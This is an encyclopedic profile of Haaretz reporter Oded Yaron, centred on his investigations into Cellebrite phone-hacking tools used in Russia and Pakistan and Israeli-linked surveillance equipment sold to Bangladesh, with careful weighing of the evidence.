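# Oded Yaron, technology reporter at Haaretz

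## Yaron's career and the subjects he covers

Oded Yaron (עודד ירון) is an Israeli journalist who reports on technology for Haaretz, a daily newspaper that publishes in Hebrew and English. His best-documented investigations trace the sale of Israeli phone-hacking tools, surveillance equipment and weapons to foreign governments, including those of Russia, Pakistan and Bangladesh. He has also written about how people argue, campaign and play online.

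Yaron was writing for Haaretz by June 2013. Readily available public sources do not show when he joined, which posts he has held, or what he has written about consumer AI products and AI regulation. They also list no talks, panels or interviews of his.

### Haaretz and its two editions

Haaretz began in 1918 as a Hebrew weekly that the British army published with the support of the Zionist movement, according to *הארץ* (2012), a lexicon entry by the Israeli media watchdog The Seventh Eye (העין השביעית). The Schocken family bought the paper in 1937 and has run it for three generations. The entry describes Haaretz as a quality newspaper that favours a free economy, a free society and the partition of the land, and ranks it third in circulation among Israel's commercial dailies. Its readership at home is therefore smaller than its reputation abroad might suggest. Much of that reputation rests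 on the English edition, which is packaged in print with the international edition of The New York Times.

Some of the paper's reporters work for both its Hebrew and English editions. According to the profile *Michael Hauser Tov* at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, Haaretz's chief political correspondent covers Israeli politics in both languages. A single investigation can appear twice, with different headlines and sometimes on different dates, so anyone counting Yaron's articles has to match the versions first. The byline is the safest guide to who wrote an article.

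News1's *הארץ בשתי שפות, בשני קולות ובשתי תמונות של המציאות* (2026), an opinion piece on an Israeli news site, accuses Haaretz of showing one picture of reality to Israelis in its Hebrew edition and another to readers abroad in its English edition. The complaint concerns the paper as a whole. Comparing the Hebrew and English texts of a particular investigation is a sensible precaution, since an editor may cut or reframe a story for readers who know less about Israel.

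By April 1997, Haaretz had a multimedia supplement called Captain Internet (קפטן אינטרנט), whose sixth issue is dated 15 April (Haaretz, 1997). It is unclear whether Yaron ever wrote for it.

### Reporting on the internet

On 17 June 2013 Haaretz published "Aligning text to the right", in which Yaron asked whether a political organisation was editing Wikipedia to suit its interests. The organisation was NGO Monitor, an Israeli group that scrutinises human rights organisations and that its critics call right-wing and partisan. Each Wikipedia article has a public history that shows which account made each change, and when. The history does not identify the person behind the account, so a reporter who suspects an organisation of editing in its own favour has to connect a username to an employee by other means.

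Two years later Yaron covered another contest over an open online system, the Dutch government's public vote for its Human Rights Tulip, an award worth 100,000 euros. B'Tselem, an Israeli organisation that documents human rights violations in the occupied territories, had been leading, but Phyoe Phyoe Aung, a Burmese activist, finished first. Israeli right-wing activists then took credit for B'Tselem's defeat. The story reached American readers through The Forward, a Jewish news outlet in New York, which lists it on the author page *Oded Yaron (Haaretz)*. According to The Forward's headline, "right-wing trolls" torpedoed the honour, but in the article's opening the activists only claim to have done so. Their claim is better evidence that they wanted B'Tselem to lose than that their votes decided the result.

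Other stories covered Israeli politics on social networks. One was about a photograph an Israeli soldier posted on Instagram, which appeared to show a Palestinian boy in the crosshairs of a sniper's rifle. It drew angry criticism after The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian news site, and other outlets picked it up. Another, which appears on a second Forward page, *Oded Yaron*, was about hundreds of Arab citizens of Israel who changed their Facebook profile pictures to ones stamped "second-class citizen". They were protesting against a proposed law that would define Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, which the Israeli parliament passed in 2018. Yaron traced the protest to Sana Jamalia, a graphic designer in Haifa, who said it started with a conversation with a friend and a piece of black humour.

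The Forward also carried lighter pieces by Yaron, one about a Facebook page written entirely in Aramaic, an ancient Semitic language, and another about whether computer games have to hurt productivity.

Yaron's subjects overlap with those of his colleague Omer Benjakob, and their work is easy to confuse. Benjakob covers technology and cybersecurity for the English edition, where he is also an editor, and his subjects include disinformation and Wikipedia, according to a contributor note in the Columbia Journalism Review, an American magazine about the press. Both men have investigated political editing of Wikipedia. Yaron wrote the 2013 article about NGO Monitor, and Benjakob wrote the later report on the Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative Israeli think tank, which appears on The Forward's page *Omer Benjakob (Haaretz)*. Benjakob reported that a Kohelet worker had secretly operated five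 "sock puppets", accounts that pose as separate people, and had used them to skew articles and debates on subjects including Israel's judicial overhaul. Benjakob has also spoken on a podcast about the Israeli police's alleged use of spyware, but those remarks don't indicate Yaron's opinions.

### Phone extraction, spyware and interception

Yaron's reports on surveillance exports involve several technologies that news coverage often lumps together as "hacking". These technologies differ in what the authorities need before using them and in what information each can collect.

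Phone extraction means copying the contents of a phone that the authorities physically hold. Police seize the phone, connect it to specialist equipment and, if it is locked, try to get past the passcode by exploiting a weakness in its hardware or software. A successful extraction can yield messages, photographs, contacts, location records and sometimes deleted files. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells such tools to police forces and other state agencies. Its main product is the Universal Forensic Extraction Device, or UFED. The owner usually knows that the phone has been taken. The copy is limited to what was on the phone at the time, but it may include years of correspondence, including messages from people the police never suspected of anything.

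Spyware lets an operator secretly monitor a phone from a distance. The operator installs it by tricking the target into opening a link, or by exploiting a flaw that requires no action from the target. It can then read messages on the phone itself, where encryption no longer protects them, and may switch on the microphone or camera. The best-known example is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments.

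Legal systems have tended to treat spyware as a form of wiretapping. A researcher interviewed in Tel Aviv University's *In English* rejects the comparison and likens using spyware to breaking into a house by fraud. The researcher also objects that spyware, unlike a burglary, harms the security of millions of other people, because it usually exploits a flaw in an operating system they also use. This second objection also has some force against phone extraction when the tool relies on a flaw the manufacturer has not yet fixed.

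The Pegasus Project, an investigation by 17 media organisations in 10 countries, made it clearer how far spyware can reach beyond its obvious targets. *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*, by Forbidden Stories, the journalism network that coordinated the project, reports that NSO's customers selected many people close to the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi for surveillance. NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio had denied in 2019 that the company had anything to do with the killing or with the targeting of Khashoggi's relatives. Selection shows that a customer was interested in someone, but investigators need technical traces from the person's phone to show that spyware infected it.

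An interception system captures mobile, Wi-Fi or internet traffic in transit. One common type imitates a mobile phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal the identity numbers of their SIM cards. The operator can use these numbers to identify who is in a building or at a demonstration. On older networks, the same equipment may also pick up calls and text messages. Other systems sit inside a telecommunications network and copy the traffic that passes through. Strong encryption hides the content of messages, but the operator may still learn who communicated with whom, when and from where. A single interception system can collect data on everyone in range, whereas extraction and spyware start with a particular phone.

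### How Israel licenses the exports

Israeli companies need government permission to sell weapons and many surveillance products abroad. Under a 2007 law, a firm that deals in controlled defence equipment, knowledge or services must apply to the Defence Ministry's Defence Export Controls Agency. A firm generally needs a marketing licence before it promotes a product to a foreign customer and an export licence before it delivers one. Officials consider the product, its destination, who will use it and for what, and they consult the Foreign Ministry.

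The Economy Ministry may be the licensing authority for products with both civilian and military uses when the customer and the purpose are civilian. The classification of a phone tool or network equipment can therefore determine which officials examine the sale, and how closely.

Firms that evade the rules risk a criminal investigation. Haaretz's *Israeli Firm Suspected of Illegally Selling Classified Spy Tech* named NFV Systems, which a secretive Israeli body was investigating on suspicion of skirting arms export controls. Such suspicions concern the seller's conduct under Israeli law, but a fully licensed sale can still give surveillance equipment to a police force that uses it against journalists or the political opposition.

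The Defence Ministry seldom discusses individual licences, so a reporter in Israel may find it easier to learn about a sale from the buyer's side. A foreign ministry or police force may publish a tender, a customs database may list the shipment, and both may name the supplier. These records can show that equipment was sold, but rarely whether Israeli officials approved the sale or whom the buyer later used the equipment to watch.

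## Cellebrite's phone-hacking tools in Russia and Pakistan

UFED copies a phone's data to a Windows computer, as Stanford CIS (2021), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, explained. Its companion program, Physical Analyzer, lets an investigator search the copy and write reports on it, according to DIMSE, a database of Israeli military and security exports. One version, UFED 4PC, runs on a computer the police already own. The system also reads SIM cards, memory cards, GPS devices and drones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli cell phone hacking system sold to Pakistan*.

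Cellebrite objects to much of the language journalists use about it. On a web page of myths and facts, it argues that opening a phone is not hacking when the law authorises it, and that its products are not spyware because investigators use them after an event, not to intercept communications or gather intelligence in real time. It is right about spyware. But legal authorisation offers little protection in a country that criminalises opposition politics, because investigators there can legally open an activist's phone.

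### Sales to Russia and Belarus

Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal agency that answers directly to President Vladimir Putin, has pursued some of his best-known critics, including the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the protest group Pussy Riot. In 2020 the committee's head said that law enforcement agencies had used Cellebrite's tools on phones 26,000 times in the previous year, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. That total does not separate political cases from ordinary crime. Legal documents are better evidence of political use, because they confirm that the committee used Cellebrite's UFED tool on the phone of Lyubov Sobol, a close associate of Navalny, and on her cameraman's device, according to *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026) by the digital rights organisation Access Now.

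Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer who campaigns against arms and surveillance exports to repressive governments, made much of this public. In September 2020 he petitioned the Tel Aviv District Court over the sales. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that the petitioners wanted the court to block exports to the Investigative Committee. Mack and 80 other activists also challenged the Defence Ministry and Cellebrite over Belarus, using documents that tied the company's technology to the persecution of political figures there.

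Belarus had been a customer for years. Dev.by, a Belarusian technology site, found 17 tenders for Cellebrite products from two state investigative bodies between 2013 and May 2019, according to Belsat's *Israeli company to stop selling cell phone hacking tech* (2021). The tenders covered devices, licence updates and technical support. Customers who need updates depend on the seller long after delivery, which gives the seller some power over them.

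On 18 March 2021 Cellebrite (2021) announced that it would immediately stop selling its products and services to customers in Russia and Belarus. Yossi Carmil, its chief executive, mentioned only a regular review of compliance policies. Others attributed the decision to public pressure. Israel Defense's *It is only a matter of time until a genocide survivor sues*, an interview with Mack, presented the halt as a win for the lawyer, and Global Voices' *Israeli phone hacking firm stops sales to Belarus and Russia* (2021) linked it to revelations about the persecution of activists and minorities. Haaretz credited its own reporting in a headline. Accounts of that coverage name the newspaper but not the reporter, so it is unknown whether Yaron contributed.

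### Yaron's report of October 2022

In its announcement, Cellebrite addressed sales and services but not what would happen to the devices the Russian authorities already had. Yaron took up that question 19 months later.

On 21 October 2022, Yaron reported in the Haaretz article *Russia still using Israeli tech to hack detainees' cellphones* that the Investigative Committee was still using Cellebrite's tools to break into the phones of people it had arrested. His evidence was the committee's own documents, which were publicly available online. GIJN describes them as official reports and training materials from 2022 that referred to Cellebrite's products. The documents supported earlier research by Mack and by vot-tak.tv, which Yaron described as an independent collective of journalists from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus.

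The committee's own documents are good evidence that it was still using the tools, because it had no obvious reason to invent a dependence on a foreign supplier that had publicly dropped it as a customer. They are weaker evidence about the details, since training materials can repeat old text, and an official report that mentions UFED may not show whose phone the investigators opened or how recent their software was.

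Yaron asked Cellebrite whether it had remotely disabled the tools it had sold to Russia. The company's lawyers replied with a letter that did not answer the question. They wrote that Cellebrite had immediately halted any Russian licences, put them on a blacklist and withdrawn all support. They added that the company had no information about the use of its products in Russia, and that any such use would violate its agreements and the law. Yaron concluded from the documents that if Cellebrite could disable its products remotely, it had not done so.

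Mack raised the same issue with the Israeli government in a letter to Amir Eshel, the director general of the Defence Ministry, and Cellebrite's chief executive. The lawyer argued that Israel should urgently order the company to stop exporting to Russia and to disable the devices the committee already had. According to Cellebrite, exports had already stopped, which left only the second demand outstanding.

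On 15 November 2022 Cellebrite (2022) called the allegations in the Israeli press "completely false" and said it knew of no use of its products in Russia. The second claim undermines the first, because a company that does not know what Russian investigators are doing with its products cannot be sure that reports about it are false. Cellebrite also said that in March 2021 it had shut down every licence it had provided to Russian entities. Its announcement at the time had not mentioned existing licences. The company had also changed its explanation, from a routine compliance review to a decision based on ethics and social responsibility.

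### The Pivovarov phone

In June 2026 The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital threats to civil society, published *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite*. The report presents evidence from the phone of Andrey Pivovarov, a former director of the opposition organisation Open Russia. Russian security services took Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg on 31 May 2021 and soon confiscated his iPhone 12 and MacBook. He gave them neither his consent nor his passwords. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in July 2022, and Russia released him in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. In 2025 he asked Citizen Lab researchers at a conference in Berlin to check the phone.

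An iPhone records an identifier for each computer that connects to it by USB. The researchers found that a computer whose identifier they had previously attributed to Cellebrite had connected to Pivovarov's phone on 17 June 2021. They concluded with high confidence that someone had used the company's tools on the phone on or around that date, while the Russian authorities held it.

A Russian government document supports them. During his prosecution, Pivovarov received a report by Interior Ministry forensic experts working on the Investigative Committee's orders. The experts wrote that they used UFED 4PC and Physical Analyzer between 15 June and 12 July 2021. They collected data from WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber and searched for the names of political organisations and people, including Pivovarov's partner, Tatiana Usmanova, and Open Russia's founder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky. They could not get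 into the MacBook because it was encrypted.

The phone record and the official report come from different sources and match on the tool and the date, so Russian investigators almost certainly used UFED three months after Cellebrite announced its exit. This confirms the central point of Yaron's article, that Russia kept using Cellebrite's tools after the company stopped selling them there. It does not authenticate the documents Yaron relied on, which concern a later period, or show that Russia received anything new from Cellebrite after March 2021. The iPhone 12 had been on sale since October 2020, so software that Cellebrite supplied before the halt may have been enough to open it.

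The Citizen Lab attributes the continued use to the way Cellebrite built the system. Much of UFED keeps working long after updates stop, and Cellebrite's systems have historically had an offline mode. Police can keep using a machine they already have, although it becomes less useful as new phones and operating systems appear.

The researchers are less certain about what happened to the data afterwards. In 2024, COLDRIVER, a hacking group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, tried to hack Anastasiya Burakova, a lawyer whose name the experts had searched for on Pivovarov's devices. The Citizen Lab says the extraction may have helped the hackers choose their targets, but that this needs more investigation. The hacking attempt came three years after the extraction, and Burakova was a public opponent of the government whom the hackers could have found without the phone.

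The Citizen Lab's report does not name Yaron. It mentions reports, more than a year after the halt, that Russia was still using Cellebrite to hack political detainees' phones, which fits his October 2022 article. The group's director, Ronald Deibert, and Access Now (2026) linked to the article twice in a letter to Cellebrite on 22 June, also without naming him. They cited investigations by Haaretz and other media as evidence that governments can use the devices long after their contracts end.

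### Cellebrite's answer

In one of the letter's ten questions, the signatories asked whether Cellebrite had ever applied the "disabling code" described in its user agreement to the devices it sold to the Russian government. Yaron had asked a similar question in 2022.

David Gee, the company's chief marketing officer, replied two days later. In *Response Requested* (2026), he wrote that any use of old Cellebrite hardware in Russia after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized", and that the hardware would now be incompatible with modern devices. He did not say whether the company had disabled it. His point about ageing equipment is reasonable for 2026, but it has little bearing on an extraction three months after the halt. Gee also asked why The Citizen Lab had not investigated Magnet Forensics, a Canadian competitor, and whether the group was biased against a company founded in Israel. According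 to The Next Web's *Russia cracked an activist's iPhone with Cellebrite* (2026), Cellebrite did not dispute that the authorities had used its tool.

On its page of myths and facts, Cellebrite states that since March 2021 it has been able to stop an internet-connected UFED from working or receiving updates once the licence expires. This does not affect machines that the police keep offline. Cellebrite also says that it is moving all licences to annual subscriptions, and that devices on these licences will stop working as soon as the subscription ends. If the change works as described, a customer that Cellebrite drops in future would lose the tool within about a year. The change would not affect offline machines that Russia bought under the old terms.

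Mack told The Next Web that the Pivovarov finding was unsurprising and followed from Cellebrite's policies. The lawyer noted that the company will not say whether it asks former customers to dismantle their tools. In The Record's *Russia used Cellebrite phone-hacking tool to crack down on dissident*, John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at The Citizen Lab, calls on Cellebrite to disable equipment remotely after credible reports of abuse and to put a cryptographic watermark on every copy its tools make. Investigators could then trace each copy to a particular device, and the company would find it harder to claim ignorance.

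It is less clear whether Russia has obtained new Cellebrite products or updates since 2021. The Russian outlet Mediazona reported that the FSB used the company's technology on the phone of Dmitry Ivanov, an anti-war activist, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to Access Now, the human rights group First Department suggested in 2024 that officials may have received software updates years after the halt. That would be hard to reconcile with Cellebrite's statements unless the updates came through a third party. This is plausible, because resellers reportedly kept supplying the Hong Kong authorities with Cellebrite technology and updates after the company stopped doing so.

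Russian complaints about shortages support the company's claim that it stopped selling. Meduza's *Russian law enforcement reportedly struggling with a shortage of smartphone hacking equipment* (2025) relays reports that sanctions and the departure of foreign suppliers had left investigators short of tools. UFED was still in use at border crossings, according to rights activists, and was available on the black market. Meduza's *What a top Russian cyber forensics conference reveals* recounts that Olga Tushkanova, an Investigative Committee official, told a Moscow conference in September 2025 that she would want Cellebrite's products if the company came back. Most likely, direct sales ended while Russian agencies kept using older machines, perhaps with additions from the black market.

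### Pakistan

In early August 2023, Haaretz reported that Pakistani police and investigators had used UFED since at least 2012. Pakistan has no diplomatic relations with Israel, and Cellebrite's user agreement bars sales there. The press accounts of the investigation name no author, so it can be credited only to Haaretz.

The Wire's *Despite Ban Pakistani Govt Agencies Used Israeli Cyber Tech Forensic Tools* gives the fullest summary of the evidence. International shipment records showed that Cellebrite's Singapore subsidiary sold products directly to Pakistani companies and to the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) until at least 2019. In 2012, a Pakistani newspaper reported that police in Sindh province had acquired a UFED device, and published a photograph showing Cellebrite's products. FIA officials said on LinkedIn that they had trained on the systems and used them regularly. In 2021,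 the FIA sought other makers' forensic equipment that could read files produced with Cellebrite's technology. That year, a Pakistani state telecommunications company listed UFED in its catalogue.

The shipment records matter most because they connect the equipment to a Cellebrite company. The other items show that Pakistani agencies had UFED, but the agencies could have bought it from a reseller without Cellebrite's knowledge. Cellebrite replied that it "does not sell to Pakistan, directly or indirectly". That denial was in the present tense and did not explain the records.

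Israel's Defence Ministry declined to comment. According to Haaretz, the ministry began overseeing exports of Cellebrite's products only in 2020, after the last sales the newspaper could date. The records therefore bear more on whether Cellebrite followed its own rules than on whether the ministry's licensing failed.

Pakistani officials largely confirmed the story. Arab News' *Pakistani investigators using 'old version' of Israeli UFED digital intelligence software* (2023) quotes anonymous serving and retired FIA officers as saying that the agency used an older version, which could recover deleted data and read smashed phones but could not open iPhones. A former director of the agency's cybercrime wing said that the latest products were too expensive and that Pakistan bought Israeli goods through agents in Turkey and Europe. Khawaja Asif, the defence minister, said in a separate interview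 that Pakistani agencies bought the best products on the international market, whatever their origin.

The accounts of purchases through agents and of direct shipments from Singapore can both be true, since different agencies may have used different routes over a decade. The claim that the software is old is harder to assess. In May 2023 the counterterrorism police in Peshawar invited bids to renew a UFED licence for two years, which suggests that at least one force expected continuing service. Even an old version can do plenty of harm. Usama Khilji, a Pakistani digital rights campaigner, told Arab News that investigators often have a person's private data by the time a court finds the person innocent. Khilji wants the law to require investigators to get a court's permission before extracting the data.

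### Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion

Haaretz also reported that Cellebrite had sold its technology to the Rapid Action Battalion, a Bangladeshi paramilitary unit accused of torturing and killing hundreds of civilians. According to DIMSE, which does not name the report's author, documents show that the battalion bought the phone-hacking tools and received training. Training suggests a closer relationship with a supplier than buying a second-hand device would.

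Cellebrite announced in 2021 that it was leaving Bangladesh, after Access Now campaigned against its plan to list on Nasdaq. It now includes Bangladesh among the countries where it has chosen not to do business, partly because of concerns about human rights and data security. The withdrawal would have cut the battalion off from official updates and support, but any machine that worked offline could have remained usable, as UFED did in Russia.

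## Surveillance equipment sold to Bangladesh

The Rapid Action Battalion was one of several Bangladeshi agencies that bought surveillance technology from Israeli suppliers. On 10 January 2023, Yaron and Khan reported further purchases by the country's communications monitoring centre, an intelligence agency and the armed forces in *Israeli Spy Tech Sold to Bangladesh, Despite Dismal Human Rights Record*. Most of the equipment intercepts phone or internet traffic rather than copying data from seized phones.

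Yaron's co-author, Zulkarnain Saer Khan, is a Bangladeshi journalist living in exile. Khan was the witness known as "Sami" in a 2021 Al Jazeera documentary, according to Direkt36, a Hungarian investigative outlet. While living in Hungary, he had seen Israelis train Bangladeshi intelligence officers there to use wiretapping equipment. Khan also appears in the Haaretz article as a critic of the Bangladeshi government. This matters little for the claims about the sales, which are based on documents, but more for the claims about how the government used the equipment. Two journalists from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, Jurre van Bergen and Sharad Vyas, also worked on the investigation.

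Neither country was supposed to allow this trade. Bangladesh does not recognise Israel, and until 2021 its passports were valid for every country except Israel. Its official documents prohibit bids from Israel. Unnamed people in the cyber industry told Yaron and Khan that Bangladesh was not on the Israeli Defence Ministry's list of approved destinations for classified technology, because officials feared that Pakistan would get hold of it.

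### The purchases

| Delivered | Seller | Buyer | Equipment | Price | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Prelysis | National Security Intelligence (NSI), the internal intelligence agency | Wi-Fi interception system | About $3m | Cypriot export records; order from the prime minister's office |
| July 2019 | Coralco Tech | Military | Equipment for "active monitoring of mobile phones" | $1.6m | Cypriot export records |
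| 2019 | U-TX | National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC) | "Web Intelligence" system | $2m | Cypriot export records |
| 2021 | U-TX | Military intelligence | Mobile phone tracking system | $0.5m | Cypriot export records |
| June 2022 | Passitora | NTMC | SpearHead interception system | $5.7m | Export and shipping records |

The prices add up to $12.8 million, the total given in BenarNews' *Report about govt purchase of Israeli spy technology rocks Bangladesh*. BenarNews counted four purchases, but the records show five deliveries from four suppliers. The price for the Prelysis system is rounded. *Haaretz reports Dhaka bought spy tech from Israeli supplier*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, puts it at $2.9 million, which would bring the total to $12.7 million.

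Bangladesh may have paid more than the value of the SpearHead shipment. The Daily Star reported that a cabinet committee approved 655.6 million taka for the surveillance vehicle in June 2021. That was roughly $7.7 million at the time, about $2 million more than the shipment's value. Training, other services or a middleman's fee could explain the difference.

### SpearHead

Passitora, formerly called WiSpear, is a Cypriot company controlled by Tal Dilian, who once commanded the technology unit of Israeli military intelligence. It belongs to the Intellexa Alliance, Dilian's network of surveillance companies, which also sells the Predator spyware. In a 2019 interview, Dilian showed Forbes a converted ambulance fitted with SpearHead equipment. The interview caused a scandal in Cyprus and led to a criminal investigation. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Dilian, but WiSpear was fined about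 one million euros for unlawfully extracting data from devices at Larnaca airport. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists puts the number of devices at more than nine million.

The SpearHead van collects data from phones within about half a kilometre over mobile and Wi-Fi networks. According to Haaretz, this includes encrypted WhatsApp messages. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert at Harvard, told BenarNews that WhatsApp's encryption is secure as far as anyone knows, and that the weak point is the phone itself. WiSpear claimed in a sales presentation that the system could also inject spyware into nearby phones and computers. Delivery records don't show whether Bangladesh bought this feature or how well it works.

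The buyer, NTMC, was an arm of Bangladesh's Home Ministry that monitored internet use and intercepted communications. A former senior official said it was connected to about 250 communications providers, all of which had to give it full access to their traffic. It could therefore already obtain ordinary calls and text messages through the phone companies. SpearHead probably appealed to NTMC because it could reach Wi-Fi networks and devices directly.

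Export records show that a SpearHead system weighing 991 kilograms went from Switzerland to Dhaka in June 2022, with Passitora as supplier and NTMC as buyer. It included the interception system, software, servers, drives and monitors. That is light for a van full of equipment, so the van may have arrived separately, or the buyers may have installed the system in a van in Bangladesh. Two sources in Bangladesh told Yaron and Khan that a new surveillance van was in service.

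The government had ordered its "Vehicle Mounted Mobile Interceptor" from a different company, Toru Group Limited. Bangladeshi documents described Toru as Swiss, but the Swiss company register did not list it. Yaron and Khan found a company of that name in the British Virgin Islands. Its Geneva address belonged to a firm that registers foreign companies. Toru's chief executive, Assaf Elias, is an Israeli citizen. Three sources said Toru had acted as a middleman for Dilian's firms in various deals.

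No single document connects the order from Toru to the shipment from Passitora, but the link is strong. NTMC expected delivery in mid-2022, according to its budget, and the SpearHead system arrived then. One of Dilian's companies advertised the system alongside a van. Toru also paid for NTMC's commander and other officials to travel to Greece in 2021 and 2022 to train on the vehicle, according to Home Ministry documents. Dilian had by then moved his headquarters to Athens.

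Later import data support the sale itself. The Daily Star (2025) investigated surveillance purchases by NTMC, the police and the Rapid Action Battalion between 2016 and 2024. It found that NTMC bought a portable surveillance system from Passitora for 521 million taka, about $5.7 million at the June 2022 exchange rate. The import and export entries may come from the same shipping paperwork, but because they match, the buyer and price are unlikely to be wrong.

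Evidence about the system's use is much weaker. The two sources in Bangladesh said the van's surveillance had led to the dismissal of seven police officers. The officers had allegedly criticised the government in a secret WhatsApp group and been in touch with members of the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). The sources are anonymous, the article does not identify the officers, and another member of the group could have leaked the messages. Forensic traces from one of the officers' phones would be better evidence.

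### Prelysis, Coralco Tech and U-TX

The Prelysis sale is the best documented of the smaller deals. In March 2019 the Bangladeshi prime minister's office ordered officials to travel to Cyprus and inspect a Wi-Fi interception system before shipment. It was exported in July. Prelysis has companies in both Israel and Cyprus under slightly different names, but the Cypriot one was dormant and the Bangladeshi order named the Israeli one, so it is hard to describe the seller as merely a foreign company with an Israeli founder. Asked whether Israel's Defence Ministry had approved the deal, the founder, Kobi Naveh, told Haaretz that he "cannot respond".

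Coralco Tech is a Singapore company owned by the Israeli Eyal Almog, who has registered a company with the same name in Israel. In 2018 the Bangladeshi army issued a tender for systems to track and locate mobile phones, and the shipment from Cyprus a year later fits that requirement. According to the Bangladeshi news site Dhaka Stream, a 2025 report by the non-profit Tech Global Institute identifies the buyer more precisely as the Directorate General of Forces Intelligence, the military intelligence agency.

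Israelis founded U-TX in Cyprus. Verint, a surveillance and data-analysis company listed on Nasdaq, bought it in 2014. In 2021 Verint moved its security business into a new company, Cognyte, and U-TX now operates under the Cognyte name. U-TX, Cognyte and U-TX's chief executive, David Heled, did not respond to Haaretz. The export records describe the products as "Web Intelligence" and a mobile phone tracking system, which is too general to establish exactly what they could do.

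### Who licensed the sales

The sellers' registrations make it difficult to say which government should have approved each sale. In Passitora's case, the supplier was Cypriot, the middleman was registered in the British Virgin Islands, the goods were shipped from Switzerland and the training took place in Greece. Coralco Tech had companies in Singapore and Israel but shipped from Cyprus.

Amir Eshel, then the outgoing director general of Israel's Defence Ministry, told The New York Times that the ministry had little power over Israelis who set up businesses abroad, The Jerusalem Post reported. He said it disturbed him that a veteran of Israeli intelligence could operate around the world without oversight. According to ICIJ, Dilian's base in Cyprus allowed him to sell without Israeli approval while still recruiting hacking experts in Israel.

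The Defence Ministry did not tell Haaretz whether it oversaw the four suppliers or had approved the sales. It said that it enforced the law against unapproved defence exports and that it did not disclose its export policy. Coralco Tech would not discuss its customers, but said its deals generally had the proper licences, including from Israel's Defence Ministry. If that applied to the Bangladeshi deal, Israel approved a sale to a country that industry sources said was off limits. The ministry reportedly cut its list of approved destinations to 37 countries during the year before the article appeared, so that list does not show what the ministry allowed in 2019.

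Cyprus also had a duty to check the exports. Its Ministry of Energy, Commerce and Industry licenses products with both civilian and military uses, and the Government of Cyprus (2022) told the European Parliament that officials assessed each application individually and had rejected several. Cypriot export records cover four of the five deliveries, so someone declared those goods when they left the island. The published entries do not show whether the ministry issued a licence or how the exporters said the goods would be used.

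In June 2023 two Cypriot officials told a parliamentary committee that Cyprus had not licensed exports of surveillance software. *Cyprus granted licenses to export surveillance software abroad, evidence shows* (Marathovouniotis, 2023) described a document showing that in December 2021 a Cypriot ministry had allowed a Nicosia company to send phone interception equipment worth more than €200,000 to Israel, for re-export to a third country. One of the two officials, the ministry's deputy director, withdrew the denial. The licence had no known connection to Bangladesh, but it illustrates how a sale can pass through two licensing systems before it reaches the customer.

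Suppliers sometimes choose such routes deliberately. The manager of Ecomtrade, a Singapore company that sold NTMC a social media monitoring system, told The Daily Star that the Dutch supplier had not wanted to export directly to Bangladesh and had asked for a reseller. The manager added that Ecomtrade did not know what the product was. Without knowing that, a reseller can hardly judge whether the equipment will harm anyone.

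### Dhaka's response

Bangladeshi officials gave inconsistent answers. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh buys Israeli advanced spy tech* reports that Asaduzzaman Khan, the home minister, told the newspaper that the country had bought nothing "from Israel directly", and that NTMC's director general, Ziaul Ahsan, said the same. Their statements are compatible with most of the Haaretz findings, which concern purchases through other countries, but are harder to reconcile with the order that named the Israeli company Prelysis.

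In Arab News' *Bangladeshi activists on alert over government’s reported purchase of Israeli spyware* (2023), Biplob Barua, a special assistant to the prime minister, says that to his knowledge the government bought no Israeli devices and calls the report part of a propaganda campaign. He offers no documents to rebut the export records.

Two days after publication, the home minister told parliament that the government was introducing an "Integrated Lawful Interception System" to monitor social media and stop "anti-state and anti-government activities". The minister called the purposes lawful, but this was a weak assurance because, as BenarNews noted, Bangladeshi law did not require intelligence and police agencies to get permission before electronically monitoring someone. The phrase "anti-government" could also cover ordinary opposition politics.

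Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption group, argued that if the report was false, the government had to prove it, according to The Daily Star's *Israeli surveillance tools*. Abdur Rashid, a retired major general who heads a security institute in Dhaka, defended such purchases to Arab News as a way to fight extremism and organised crime. He said he had seen no information that the authorities were using the devices against the opposition. Both positions were reasonable on the evidence then available, because the documents showed that the equipment had arrived and the government had not explained the rules for its use.

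### Consequences in Europe and Bangladesh

Within months, the European Parliament (2023) included the delivery of the surveillance vehicle and the training in Greece in a May report on spyware. It cited Haaretz as its source and did not independently confirm the findings. In June the Parliament called on Cyprus to repeal spyware export permits, according to CBN's *EP calls on Cyprus to repeal spyware export permits*, but its recommendations were not binding. The United States blacklisted two of Dilian's companies that summer and later imposed sanctions on Dilian himself. ICIJ connects the blacklisting to the use of Predator against a journalist and an opposition politician in Greece, so the Bangladesh report should not be credited with it.

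A student-led uprising toppled Bangladesh's Awami League government in August 2024. According to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA, 2025), the interim government then dismissed and arrested the head of NTMC, who was implicated in the use of excessive force against protesters. The published reason concerns the protests, not the purchases from Israeli suppliers.

After the change of government, The Daily Star counted 13.82 billion taka of surveillance purchases between 2016 and 2024, of which NTMC accounted for about 9 billion. The Passitora system made up less than 6% of NTMC's share. The largest contract, worth 5.47 billion taka, went to the American company Yaana Technologies and its British subsidiary for the interception system that the home minister had described to parliament. Dhaka Stream reports Tech Global Institute's broader estimate of nearly $190 million between 2015 and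 2025, including at least $40 million for technology of Israeli origin. The sales Yaron and Khan documented were therefore a significant part of the Israeli trade but a small part of Bangladesh's total surveillance spending.

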